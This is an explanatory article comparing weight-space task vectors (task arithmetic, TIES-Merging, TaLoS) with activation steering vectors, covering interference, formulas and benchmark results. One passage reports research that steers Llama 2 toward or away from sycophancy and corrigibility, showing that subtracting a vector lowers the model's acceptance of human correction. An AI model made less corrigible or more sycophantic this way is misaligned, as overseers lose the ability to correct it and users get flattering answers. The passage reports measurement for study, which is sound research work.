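# Interference in model merging and in activation steering: do the same causes and remedies apply?

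## What are task vectors and steering vectors, and why compare them?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Its *weights* are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every text. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Its *activations* are intermediate results that the model computes anew for each text. A developer can change a trained model's behavior by changing either. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, changes the weights. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds to the activations while the model runs.

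In both cases the change is a vector, a list of numbers, and vectors of the same length can be added. A developer with one vector for politeness and another for brevity could add the two in the hope of making a model polite and brief without new training. Often, though, one of the effects fades or an unwanted behaviour appears, a problem called *interference*. People who combine fine-tuned weights have studied it for several years and offer explanations and remedies. Whether any of these help with steering depends on how similar the two kinds of vector are.

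### The two vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers (GPT-3 has 96). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in terms of the *residual stream*, a running vector for each token. The stream starts as the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the input. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. It may have anywhere from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays there for later layers to use unless one of them cancels it. The same is true of a vector that an experimenter adds, which is why the residual stream is the usual place to steer.

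Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no privileged basis. If you rotated it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave the same. So a single coordinate of the stream, say the 500th, need not mean anything on its own. This matters here because some of the best-known methods for repairing merged weights work one coordinate at a time.

The vector on the weight side comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Take a model with weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, fine-tune it on some task to get weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$, and subtract:

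$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

The result is a *task vector*. It has one entry per weight, and each entry records how far fine-tuning moved that weight. (Some work on in-context learning uses the same name for a vector of activations, which is a different object.) To apply a task vector, one adds a scaled copy to the weights $\theta$ of a model with the same architecture:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau$$

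If $\theta$ is the original model, $\lambda = 1$ gives the fine-tuned model. Setting $\lambda = 0.5$ moves the weights halfway there, and a negative $\lambda$ moves them in the opposite direction, which is meant to remove a skill. To combine several tasks, one adds their vectors and scales the sum. Ilharco and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by performance on held-out data, since no theory gives its value. They call the procedure *task arithmetic*, and it worked well enough on image and text models to start a line of research.

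A *steering vector* $v$ goes into the residual stream instead. At a chosen layer, the stream $h$ of a token becomes

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and the sign. The hard part is finding a $v$ that stands for, say, flattery. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a method that needs almost no data in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023): run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one set of activations from the other. A single pair gives a noisy vector, though, and the results vary a good deal with the behaviour and the prompt.

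*Contrastive activation addition*, now the standard way to obtain $v$, averages over hundreds of pairs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built the pairs from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. The model runs on each, and the experimenter records the residual stream at that letter. If $a_L(p, c)$ is the activation at layer $L$ for question $p$ with answer $c$, and $D$ is the set of questions with their positive and negative answers $c^+$ and $c^-$, then

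$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{D} \left[ a_L(p, c^+) - a_L(p, c^-) \right]$$

Since the question is the same on both sides, most of what belongs to the question cancels.

Panickssery and colleagues rescaled the vectors for their seven behaviours to a common size and added them at one layer, at every token after the user's prompt. In the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, the effects were largest at layer 13 and its neighbours. In the 13-billion version, the effects were uneven across behaviours. For corrigibility, meaning acceptance of correction by humans, the average probability of the answer matching the behaviour was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, the probability was 0.63 without steering and fell in both cases, to 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. Larger multipliers made the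 model's free text worse, which limits how much of the vector one can add.

Researchers add the vector at different positions in the text. Turner and colleagues added theirs at the start, whereas *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) describes adding it at every token. Two experiments with the same $v$ and $\alpha$ may therefore be rather different interventions.

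### Measuring direction, and shrinking a weight change

To say how far two vectors point the same way, both fields use *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for orthogonal vectors (those at right angles) and -1 for vectors in opposite directions, regardless of their length. Panickssery and colleagues used it to show that steering vectors for the same behaviour are more alike when they come from neighbouring layers than from distant ones. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different image tasks are close to orthogonal, with the largest exceptions among similar tasks, such as reading digits.

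How small a cosine must be to count as "close to orthogonal" depends on the number of dimensions, which is a reason not to compare raw cosines between steering vectors with those between task vectors. For two random vectors with $d$ entries, the cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ away from zero. That is about 0.009 in GPT-3's residual stream, which has 12,288 dimensions, and about 0.0000024 for vectors over all 175 billion weights. A cosine of 0.01 is therefore near the chance level for two steering vectors, but some four thousand times the chance level for two full task vectors. These figures are only a rough guide, because real vectors are not random draws.

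Fine-tuning does not have to move every weight independently. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and train two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product serves as the change. For an input $x$ the layer then computes

$$W_0 x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ is $d \times k$, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small; Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough. For a square matrix of width 12,288, rank 4 means training about 98,000 numbers instead of 151 million. When they adapted only two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3 at that rank, the stored file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W_0$, so a LoRA yields a task vector just as other fine-tuning does, but its change to each matrix has rank at most $r$.

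### How they differ in use

The formulas $\theta + \lambda\tau$ and $h + \alpha v$ look almost the same, but $\tau$ has far more entries than $v$. A full task vector for GPT-3 would have 175 billion entries, about 14 million for each of the 12,288 in a steering vector.

They also act in different places. Full fine-tuning can change every layer, so a task vector affects the computation from the first layer onward and at every token. A steering vector is added at one layer, at whichever tokens the experimenter picks, and leaves the computation in earlier layers unchanged.

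The two kinds of vector also differ in how their effects depend on the input. If fine-tuning changes a matrix by $\Delta W$, the extra output for an input $x$ is $\Delta W x$, which may be large for one text and close to zero for another. Steering adds the same $\alpha v$ to every text. (Formally, adding a constant at every token is also a small weight change, to a bias.) The final effect of steering still varies, because later layers respond differently depending on what else is in the stream. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists among the main limitations of contrastive activation addition that it does not account for how much of the behaviour the context has already brought out, so $\alpha$ alone does not determine how the steered model will behave. The same dependence affects sums of steering vectors, since the first vector changes the state of the stream to which the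 second is added.

Making a task vector requires training, which uses backward passes through the network to work out how each weight should change, whereas a contrastive steering vector needs only forward passes. Panickssery and colleagues report that fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples took 10 minutes on two graphics processors, while making a steering vector took under five minutes on one. The steering vector therefore took less than a quarter of the processor time and also used less memory, a useful but modest saving.

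To undo a steering vector, one stops adding it, which is possible even in the middle of a sentence. A LoRA is nearly as easy to remove, since subtracting $BA$ restores the original weights. However, folding $BA$ into the weights makes it awkward to serve users who need different LoRAs in the same batch. Full fine-tuning can also be undone by anyone who kept the task vector and can subtract it, but not from the fine-tuned weights alone.

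### Where the comparison came from

Turner and colleagues first presented their method in a 2023 forum post about steering the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2-XL. The post mentioned task arithmetic only in one sentence of a footnote. A commenter who had looked for a discussion of it asked for more detail, including whether adding vectors to weights rather than activations made a big difference and whether anyone had measured it. Turner and colleagues replied that their work was very different, and added a paragraph calling task arithmetic a "dual" version of activation additions. They wrote that task arithmetic needed fine-tuning, while their own method did not change the weights.

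Another participant saw a real difference in compute, arguing that one forward pass on a tiny amount of data took orders of magnitude less than training. The authors also hoped that steering would reach things that fine-tuning could not. They reasoned that a model trained to produce nice-sounding words may learn only that, while a vector added to its activations might engage whatever machinery for niceness it already has. They acknowledged that this was speculative, and thought that task vectors would probably be the more important of the two if steering changed only style. They also granted that fine-tuning might share one of the advantages they claimed for steering, the ability to combine several edits.

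A second critic, by contrast, saw both methods as ways to find a direction and push the model along it. On this view, taking a difference of averages is more or less one step of gradient descent (the procedure used to train networks), and a trick that works on weights will usually work on activations. The first commenter cared less about whether the methods were the same than about having both, because their strengths differ. For example, a disposition that the current text does not trigger might be visible in the weights but absent from the activations.

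The compute argument has held up, though the measured gap for contrastive activation addition is far smaller than "orders of magnitude", a phrase that referred to vectors from a single pair of prompts. The gradient-descent argument is only partly right. One gradient step of logistic regression, starting from zero and with equally many positive and negative examples, gives a vector along the difference between the average positive and average negative activations. But that step trains a classifier to tell two sets of activations apart, whereas fine-tuning trains the model to produce one of two answers. The direction that best separates the activations may not be the one that best changes the output.

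Both sides agreed that a direct experiment would be worth running. In the discussion under the forum post *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions*, one participant proposed using the same prompt pairs to build a sycophancy vector and to fine-tune the model, training only the layer where the vector is added. Panickssery and colleagues used the same questions for both methods but fine-tuned the entire model, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of where it is applied.

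Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, studied pairs of trained networks whose weights can be blended without losing accuracy. They found that at almost every layer, a network with averaged weights has approximately the average of the two networks' activations. In another forum thread, a commenter took this and other recent results as a link between task arithmetic and steering, and made the original suggestion that remedies from one field might work in the other. The commenter proposed trying improvements to task arithmetic on activations, and also suggested using methods for erasing a concept from activations to remove a task from weights. The finding makes such transfers plausible but doesn't guarantee them, because the difference between two networks' activations can change from one text to the next, whereas a steering vector stays the same.

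Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations* that steering is a form of model adaptation, like fine-tuning and prompting. They rate the methods on eight criteria, four of which matter most here. A plus means that published work commonly demonstrates the property, a minus means that it reports a limitation, and "mixed" means that the evidence is thin or conflicting.

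| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Steering by activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs little data | − | mixed | + |
| Needs little computing | − | + | + |
| Combines with other changes | − | + | mixed |
| Reversible | − | + | + |

Ostermann and colleagues present the ratings as indicative, and the row on combining changes is the least secure. They write that combining several LoRAs cleanly remains difficult, which fits poorly with the plus. For steering, part of the evidence they cite that vectors can be added comes from Ilharco and colleagues, who added changes to weights. That does not by itself show how two steering vectors will behave together.

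## What happens when fine-tuning changes are added or subtracted?

Ilharco and colleagues introduced three operations on task vectors: addition, negation (subtracting a vector), and analogy, which combines the vectors of three related tasks into one for a fourth task that has no labelled examples. Their tests of negation and addition became the benchmark for much of the later work.

### The founding experiments

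Most of the tests used CLIP, a model from OpenAI that classifies an image by matching it to written labels. A user can change the labels without adding any weights, so copies fine-tuned on different tasks keep the same shape and their vectors can be summed. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of CLIP on eight tasks: car models, textures, scenes, traffic signs, two collections of satellite images and two of digits. They then subtracted each vector in turn and measured accuracy on its own task and on a control task, the large general image collection ImageNet. For the largest CLIP model the averages were:

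| | Accuracy on the task to forget (%) | Accuracy on the control task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning (vector added) | 94.0 | 72.6 |
| Vector subtracted | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 |

The random vector reduced performance on the control task as much as the real one did but barely changed performance on the target task, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make more errors on the target task, also ruined its performance on nearly everything else.

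The loss on the control task is small partly because of how $\lambda$ was chosen. Ilharco and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the largest that preserved at least 95% of the original control accuracy. The informative result is therefore how far accuracy on the target task fell within that limit.

They did something similar with GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, fine-tuning it on highly toxic internet comments and then subtracting the resulting weight changes from the original model. The share of a thousand generated texts that a classifier rated toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9 (again, they had picked the largest $\lambda$ that kept the rise within half a point). Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, the more obvious remedy, did worse on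 both measures, with 1.8% of texts rated toxic and a perplexity of 17.2. Subtraction had a much weaker effect on GPT-2 Small, where the toxic share fell from 3.7% to 2.5%.

For addition, they report *normalised accuracy*, which divides the merged model's accuracy on each task by that of a model fine-tuned on that task alone. Models merged for pairs of image tasks averaged 98.9%. With all eight vectors available, the best merged model reached 91.2%, compared with 99.4% for a single model trained on all eight tasks together. Addition also worked on language models that other people had trained. Merging pairs of fine-tuned versions of T5, a Google text model, gave 96.7%, using versions downloaded from a public site.

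Values of $\lambda$ between 0.3 and 0.5 were close to the best in many cases. Rough geometry makes this plausible. The sum of eight orthogonal vectors of equal length is $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ times as long as each one, and multiplying the sum by 0.3 reduces this to 0.85. The merged model is then about as far from the original as a single specialist is, but it includes only 30% of each trained change.

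For an analogy, suppose that Amazon reviews come with sentiment labels and Yelp reviews do not. The missing vector is estimated as

$$\hat\tau_{\text{Yelp, sentiment}} = \tau_{\text{Amazon, sentiment}} + (\tau_{\text{Yelp, text}} - \tau_{\text{Amazon, text}})$$

where the two "text" vectors come from training on the unlabelled reviews. On Yelp, the smallest T5 scored 88.6% after training on Amazon labels, 89.9% with the analogy and 91.1% after training on real Yelp labels. For the largest T5 the three figures were 95.0%, 95.1% and 95.5%, so there was little left to gain. A more striking test built a vector for pictures of kings from vectors for queens, men and women. The three sizes of CLIP then recognised 30%, 94% and 100% of the kings, from a starting point of zero. But the test had only 50 pictures per category, and the starting point was zero because the experimenters had relabelled the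 class "something".

### Why adding weights can work at all

The output of a neural network is not a linear function of its weights, and averaging the weights of two independently trained networks usually produces a useless network. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces much of this failure to the order of the hidden units. Swapping two units, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. Two networks with different starting points may therefore have the same feature in different units, and averaging their weights mixes unrelated features. Copies fine-tuned from one model largely avoid this problem because each unit starts with the same role in every copy.

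Such copies also stay close together. For the average of two models, Song and Zheng give the bound

$$\mathcal{L}\left(\tfrac{\theta_1 + \theta_2}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\right) \le \frac{s}{8}\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss (the error that training reduces) and $s$ limits how quickly its slope can change. Halving the distance between the models cuts the possible penalty to a quarter.

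The bound guarantees only that the merged model's loss on a task won't be much higher than the average of the two original models' losses. If $\theta_1$ has learned the task and $\theta_2$ has not, that average is halfway between a good loss and a bad one. The bound therefore rules out a collapse when the distance is small, but it doesn't explain how a merged model can keep nearly all of both skills.

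A shared starting point is not enough to combine skills by addition; that ability seems to come from pre-training. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) repeated the addition experiment with random starting weights instead of pre-trained ones. The smallest model averaged 48.5% accuracy when fine-tuned on single tasks. Adding all eight task vectors to the starting weights gave 5.5%, against 5.3% before any training.

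### Weight disentanglement

What would it take for several vectors to work side by side without interference? Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues write it as a condition on the network's output $f(x; \theta)$ for an input $x$. Let $\mathcal{D}_t$ be the set of inputs that belong to task $t$, with no input in two sets. Then

$$f\Big(x;\, \theta_0 + \sum_{t} \lambda_t \tau_t\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\, \theta_0 + \lambda_t \tau_t) & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{D}_t \\ f(x;\, \theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to no task} \end{cases}$$

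A model with all eight vectors must respond to a satellite image exactly as if it had only the satellite vector. It must respond to an image from none of the eight tasks as the original model would. This property is called *weight disentanglement*. It concerns only interference, so a disentangled model can still be bad at its tasks.

The requirement that tasks share no inputs suits image collections but poorly fits behaviours like politeness and brevity, which are both supposed to affect the same reply. Such behaviours need a different standard of non-interference.

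To measure departures from the condition for two tasks, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues count how often the second vector changes the model's answer on the first task's inputs, and the reverse:

$$\xi(\lambda_1, \lambda_2) = \sum_{t=1}^{2} \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_t}\big[\, f(x;\, \theta_0 + \lambda_t \tau_t) \neq f(x;\, \theta_0 + \lambda_1 \tau_1 + \lambda_2 \tau_2) \,\big]$$

Here $f$ is the predicted label. In CLIP, this error was low near the original weights and grew when the scales went above 1, which fits the finding that the best $\lambda$ is usually below 1.

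An obvious candidate explanation is that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that a first-order approximation holds:

$$f(x;\, \theta_0 + \tau) \approx f(x;\, \theta_0) + \tau^\top \nabla_\theta f(x;\, \theta_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ measures how much the output responds to a small change in each weight. The effects of several vectors add up on the right-hand side. If the approximation were exact, averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models would give the same result as running both and averaging their outputs. Ilharco and colleagues found some support for this: the two procedures gave nearly the same accuracy, with a correlation of 0.99.

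Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the explanation by taking ordinary task vectors and applying them to the linear formula instead of the real network. They also tried fine-tuning the linear version itself, so that the vectors were made for it. These are the results for the smallest CLIP model, which started at 48.4% on the eight tasks:

| | Eight vectors added: accuracy (%) | Eight vectors added: normalised accuracy (%) | One vector subtracted: accuracy left on its task (%) |
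|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.4 | 76.5 | 24.0 |
| Linearised after fine-tuning | 57.1 | 81.9 | 14.8 |
| Fine-tuned in linear form | 76.5 | 85.4 | 10.9 |

Linearising the model after fine-tuning lowered its accuracy by 14 points, so the parts of the network that the approximation leaves out must contribute to the success of addition. Yet the linearised model showed less interference. It kept a larger share of the accuracy of the models fine-tuned on single tasks, and subtracting a vector removed the targeted ability more thoroughly.

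Normalised accuracy can be high because the specialists were weak. A vector that taught the model nothing would score 100%, because there would be no improvement to lose. The specialists appear to have averaged around 93% in the ordinary network but only around 70% in the version linearised afterwards (the first column divided by the second), and that lower accuracy by itself makes a high ratio easier to reach. The negation result does not have this problem, and neither does the direct measure $\xi$, which stayed low over a wider range of scales in the linearised models.

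Fine-tuning in linear form recovers most of the lost skill and keeps the lower interference, but the model takes two to three times as long to run and needs about twice the memory to train. The benefit is smaller in larger models. In the largest CLIP model, accuracy after addition was 88.5% with linear fine-tuning, compared with 85.1% for the ordinary network.

### Training for disentanglement

Even in a perfectly linear model, one task's vector may affect another task's inputs. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, spell out the missing condition:

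$$\tau_t^\top \nabla_\theta f(x;\, \theta_0) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{D}_{t'},\ t' \neq t$$

The task vector has to be orthogonal to the gradients on the *other* tasks' inputs. Two task vectors can be orthogonal to each other without meeting this condition.

Enforcing it directly would require data from every other task during fine-tuning, which people who train models separately do not have. The way round this in TaLoS, the method that Iurada and colleagues propose, is to change only weights to which the output is insensitive on any task. They score each weight $j$ by its Fisher information, the average squared response of the model's log-probabilities to that weight:

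$$F_{jj} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y|x)} \left[ \left( \frac{\partial \log p(y|x)}{\partial \theta_j} \right)^2 \right]$$

TaLoS then freezes the weights with high scores and fine-tunes the rest, typically 10% of the total or fewer. For this to work, mostly the same weights have to be insensitive across tasks. To check this, Iurada and colleagues used data from one task to find the 10% of weights with the lowest scores, then set those weights to zero. The models kept their original accuracy on all the tasks, not only the one that supplied the data.

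The table compares TaLoS with the two older kinds of fine-tuning on the eight image tasks for the smallest CLIP model and on seven language tasks for the largest T5 model. The original CLIP model scored 47.7%, and the original T5 model scored 51.7%.

| | CLIP, addition (%) | CLIP, addition, normalised (%) | CLIP, left after negation (%) | T5, addition (%) | T5, addition, normalised (%) | T5, left after negation (%) |
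|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3 | 76.9 | 24.0 | 75.4 | 85.3 | 41.5 |
| Linear form | 76.7 | 85.9 | 11.2 | 69.4 | 79.0 | 41.4 |
| TaLoS | 79.7 | 90.7 | 11.0 | 79.1 | 90.6 | 37.2 |

In the T5 columns, which matter most for language models, the linear form did worse at addition than ordinary fine-tuning. TaLoS improved on both, though negation remained hard for every method. TaLoS also takes less time and memory to train. In the largest CLIP model, a TaLoS training step took 0.33 seconds, compared with 1.23 for ordinary fine-tuning and 1.65 for the linear form, and peak memory was 7.8 gibibytes, compared with 18.6 for ordinary fine-tuning.

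The mathematical guarantee of zero interference holds only if fine-tuning has no effect at all, so some trade-off between learning and isolation remains. TaLoS is also a training method, so it can't help someone merge models that already exist.

### How the similarity of tasks enters

The image tasks in the founding experiments were largely unrelated. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, asked what happens when tasks are related, and proved results for a one-layer, single-head transformer. In their setting, each task has a pattern $\mu$, which is a unit vector. An input is a series of tokens, and its label depends on whether more of them equal $\mu$ or $-\mu$. Other tokens don't affect the label. The similarity of two tasks is $\rho = \mu_1^\top \mu_2$, which is positive for aligned tasks, zero for irrelevant ones and negative for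 contradictory ones.

The merged model has weights $\theta_0 + \tau_1 + \lambda\tau_2$. For aligned or irrelevant tasks, Li and colleagues proved that it does well on both if

$$\lambda \ge 1 - \rho + \beta$$

where $\beta$ is a small constant. Irrelevant tasks thus need roughly the whole second vector, while closely aligned tasks need only a little of it, because the first vector already does most of the work. A very large $\lambda$ is still a bad idea, since the possible error on the first task grows with $|\lambda|\beta$. For contradictory tasks they found no value that serves both.

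Subtraction reverses the pattern. If the tasks are irrelevant to each other or contradictory, a negative $\lambda$ that is not too large in magnitude provably makes the model lose the second task and keep the first. If the tasks are aligned, this is possible only when their similarity is small.

An experiment with a real image model followed the same lines. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the digits were coloured. In the first dataset 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even digits green. The second dataset had nearly the same colours (aligned), the opposite colours (contradictory) or colours unrelated to the digit (irrelevant). Each cell gives accuracy on the first and then the second task, at the best $\lambda$:

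| Relation between the tasks | Aim: keep both (%) | Aim: keep the first, forget the second (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 91.8 / 88.4 | 95.0 / 50.3 |
| Aligned | 95.6 / 92.5 | 95.2 / 90.5 |
| Contradictory | 79.5 / 62.5 | 94.2 / 5.0 |

For aligned tasks the best $\lambda$ for forgetting was zero, meaning that no amount of subtraction helped. For contradictory tasks, the model that was right only 5.0% of the time has a strong but mistaken rule, presumably that red means odd in a dataset where red means even. A model that had forgotten the task would be right about half the time, as in the irrelevant case, because there are only two possible answers.

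### Subtracting one vector and adding many

Adding vectors works less well as their number grows. Ilharco and colleagues found that the performance gap between a merged model and the models fine-tuned for each task widened as the number of tasks increased, and that the best merged model often used only some of the available vectors. A high learning rate, which makes fine-tuning take larger steps, also hurt merged models more than it hurt single fine-tuned models.

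When only one vector is subtracted, there is no second vector for it to clash with, so failures have other causes. Ilharco and colleagues observed that subtraction removes less when fine-tuning had improved the model less, as with recognising celebrities' faces. They suggest that a small improvement gives no clear direction to reverse. This makes it harder to remove a bad habit that a model already has strongly, because the model will gain little from being trained to show it.

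Subtraction can also remove more than intended. Li and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft language model, on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a vector for the first Harry Potter book. A score for how closely the model's text matched the original fell by 37% for that book, 35% for the second Harry Potter book and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. With a LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, the drops were 36%, 24% and 14%.

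A method that improves addition may therefore fail to help subtraction, or even harm it. Iurada and colleagues tested TIES-Merging, which trims small entries and resolves sign conflicts before averaging, on both operations. In the largest CLIP model, it raised accuracy after addition from 86.1% to 88.2%, but after subtraction, accuracy on the task to be forgotten was 24.5% with TIES-Merging and 20.6% without it. In the smallest T5 model, ordinary subtraction lowered accuracy on that task from 55.7% to 43.1%, while subtraction with TIES-Merging lowered it only to 55.0%. A single vector has no sign conflicts to resolve, so trimming is the likely cause.

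## How do trimming and sign election repair a merged model?

TIES-Merging did poorly at subtraction in the tests by Iurada and colleagues, but its designers built it for addition. It addresses two problems with averaging that Yadav, Tam and colleagues identified in *Resolving Interference When Merging Models* (2023). Some models may leave a weight almost unchanged, and others may move it in opposite directions. Both effects pull the average change in that weight towards zero.

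Suppose one of eight models raised a weight by 0.8 while the other seven barely changed it. The average change is about 0.1, an eighth of the first model's change. If instead one model raised the weight by 0.8 and another lowered it by 0.8, the two changes cancel and the merged model keeps neither.

Opposite signs cancel in a sum just as they do in an average. Adding seven zeros to 0.8 leaves 0.8, so summing alone does not dilute a change. The scale $\lambda$ does, because it is usually well below 1 and shrinks even the entries that only one model changed.

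### Measuring redundancy and sign conflicts

Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned eleven models on different language tasks with (IA)³, a method that trains only a few vectors for rescaling activations. To measure redundancy, they kept the largest entries of each task vector, set the rest to zero and tested each model on its own task. Average performance was about the same with only the top 20% of entries as with all of them. So a single model doesn't need its small changes, but this test doesn't show whether they do any harm in a merge.

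They counted a sign conflict at each coordinate where at least one trimmed vector was positive and at least one was negative. Conflicts appeared with only two models, and their share grew as more models joined. Some growth is inevitable. If each vector kept a random fifth of its entries with random signs, two models would conflict at 2% of coordinates, eight at 31% and eleven at 46%. The count shows that conflicts are common, but it doesn't measure how much they harm the merged model.

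A further experiment reversed the signs of some entries in a single task vector without changing their sizes. Reversing many of the largest entries ruined performance, while reversing small ones made little difference. The authors' poster sums up their view as "Sign is more important than Size". That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because reversing an entry changes the weight twice as much as deleting it. For an entry of 0.8, the change is 1.6 instead of 0.8.

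Yadav and colleagues provided the best evidence that signs matter in a merge. They trained one model on all eleven tasks together and used the signs of its parameter changes in place of the elected signs. The merged model's average score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1, so better signs would evidently help a great deal. But getting these signs required the joint training that merging is supposed to avoid, and they contain information about how the tasks fit together that a vote among separate models cannot supply.

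### The three steps

TIES-Merging starts from task vectors $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$ that share a pre-trained model. Write $\tau_{t,j}$ for the entry of vector $t$ at coordinate $j$.

Trimming keeps the $k$% of entries with the largest magnitude in each vector and sets the others to zero. Usually $k = 20$. We call the trimmed vectors $\hat\tau_t$.

The election step chooses one sign per coordinate:

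$$\gamma_j = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{n} \hat\tau_{t,j}\Big)$$

The sum is positive when the positive entries have the larger total magnitude. Song and Zheng call this majority voting, but the votes are weighted by magnitude, so one large entry can outweigh several small ones.

The last step, the *disjoint mean*, averages only the entries that have the elected sign. If $A_j$ is the set of vectors for which $\operatorname{sgn}(\hat\tau_{t,j}) = \gamma_j$, then

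$$\tau_{\text{merged},j} = \frac{1}{|A_j|} \sum_{t \in A_j} \hat\tau_{t,j}$$

Where trimming has left only zeros, the merged entry is zero. The final model is $\theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\,\tau_{\text{merged}}$, as in task arithmetic.

### A worked example

Take three task vectors with six entries each, and trim each to its three largest entries (in bold).

| Coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
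|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector A | **0.9** | **0.6** | **−0.4** | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Vector B | 0.1 | **0.8** | **−0.5** | −0.2 | **−0.9** | 0.2 |
| Vector C | −0.1 | **0.7** | **1.2** | 0.1 | 0.2 | **−0.6** |
| Plain average | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Plain sum | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| TIES-Merging | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |

At coordinate 1, only A has a large entry. Averaging cuts it to a third, whereas TIES-Merging discards the two small entries and divides by one instead of three, which keeps A's full change. The same happens to B's entry at coordinate 5. At coordinate 6, the small entries of A and B cancel half of C's entry in the sum, and trimming removes those small entries.

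All three vectors have the same sign at coordinate 2. TIES-Merging averages their values to get 0.7, while summing them gives 2.1, far more than the value in any one vector.

Coordinate 3 has the sign conflict. A and B are negative, with a total magnitude of 0.9, and C is positive with 1.2, so the elected sign is positive and the merged entry is 1.2. The merge discards the changes from A and B and applies a large change in the opposite direction. The plain average of 0.1 is closer to both of their original values. Sign election therefore relies on the assumption that fully preserving one side's changes at each coordinate does less damage overall than using an average that is slightly off for every model.

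The example also shows why comparisons at equal $\lambda$ mislead. The TIES result has length 1.98, against 0.83 for the average and 2.49 for the sum. The average and the sum point in the same direction, so changing $\lambda$ turns one into the other. No value of $\lambda$ turns either into the TIES result, which points in a different direction (its cosine similarity with the sum is 0.74) because the TIES mean divides by three at coordinate 2 and by one at every other coordinate where an entry survives. A fair test has to tune $\lambda$ separately for each method. Otherwise, a gain from a better length may look like a gain from resolving conflicts.

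*Ties Merging*, a documentation page for the merging library FusionBench, describes a version that by default adds the agreeing entries instead of averaging them. In the example, this would change coordinate 2 from 0.7 back to 2.1 and leave the rest unchanged. With image and language models, average performance in that library peaked at a $\lambda$ of around 0.3 for both TIES-Merging and task arithmetic. At higher values it declined, eventually falling below that of the original model. A $\lambda$ meant for the mean may therefore be much too large for the sum.

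### The original gains

Yadav and colleagues merged T5 models fine-tuned on seven language tasks and CLIP models fine-tuned on eight image tasks. These are the average scores, with $\lambda$ tuned on validation data for task arithmetic and TIES-Merging:

| | Separate models | Plain average | Task arithmetic | TIES-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, 7 tasks | 82.8 | 65.9 | 73.2 | 73.9 |
| T5-Large, 7 tasks | 88.8 | 59.6 | 73.3 | 76.9 |
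| Smallest CLIP, 8 tasks | 90.5 | 65.8 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| Largest CLIP, 8 tasks | 94.2 | 79.6 | 84.5 | 86.0 |

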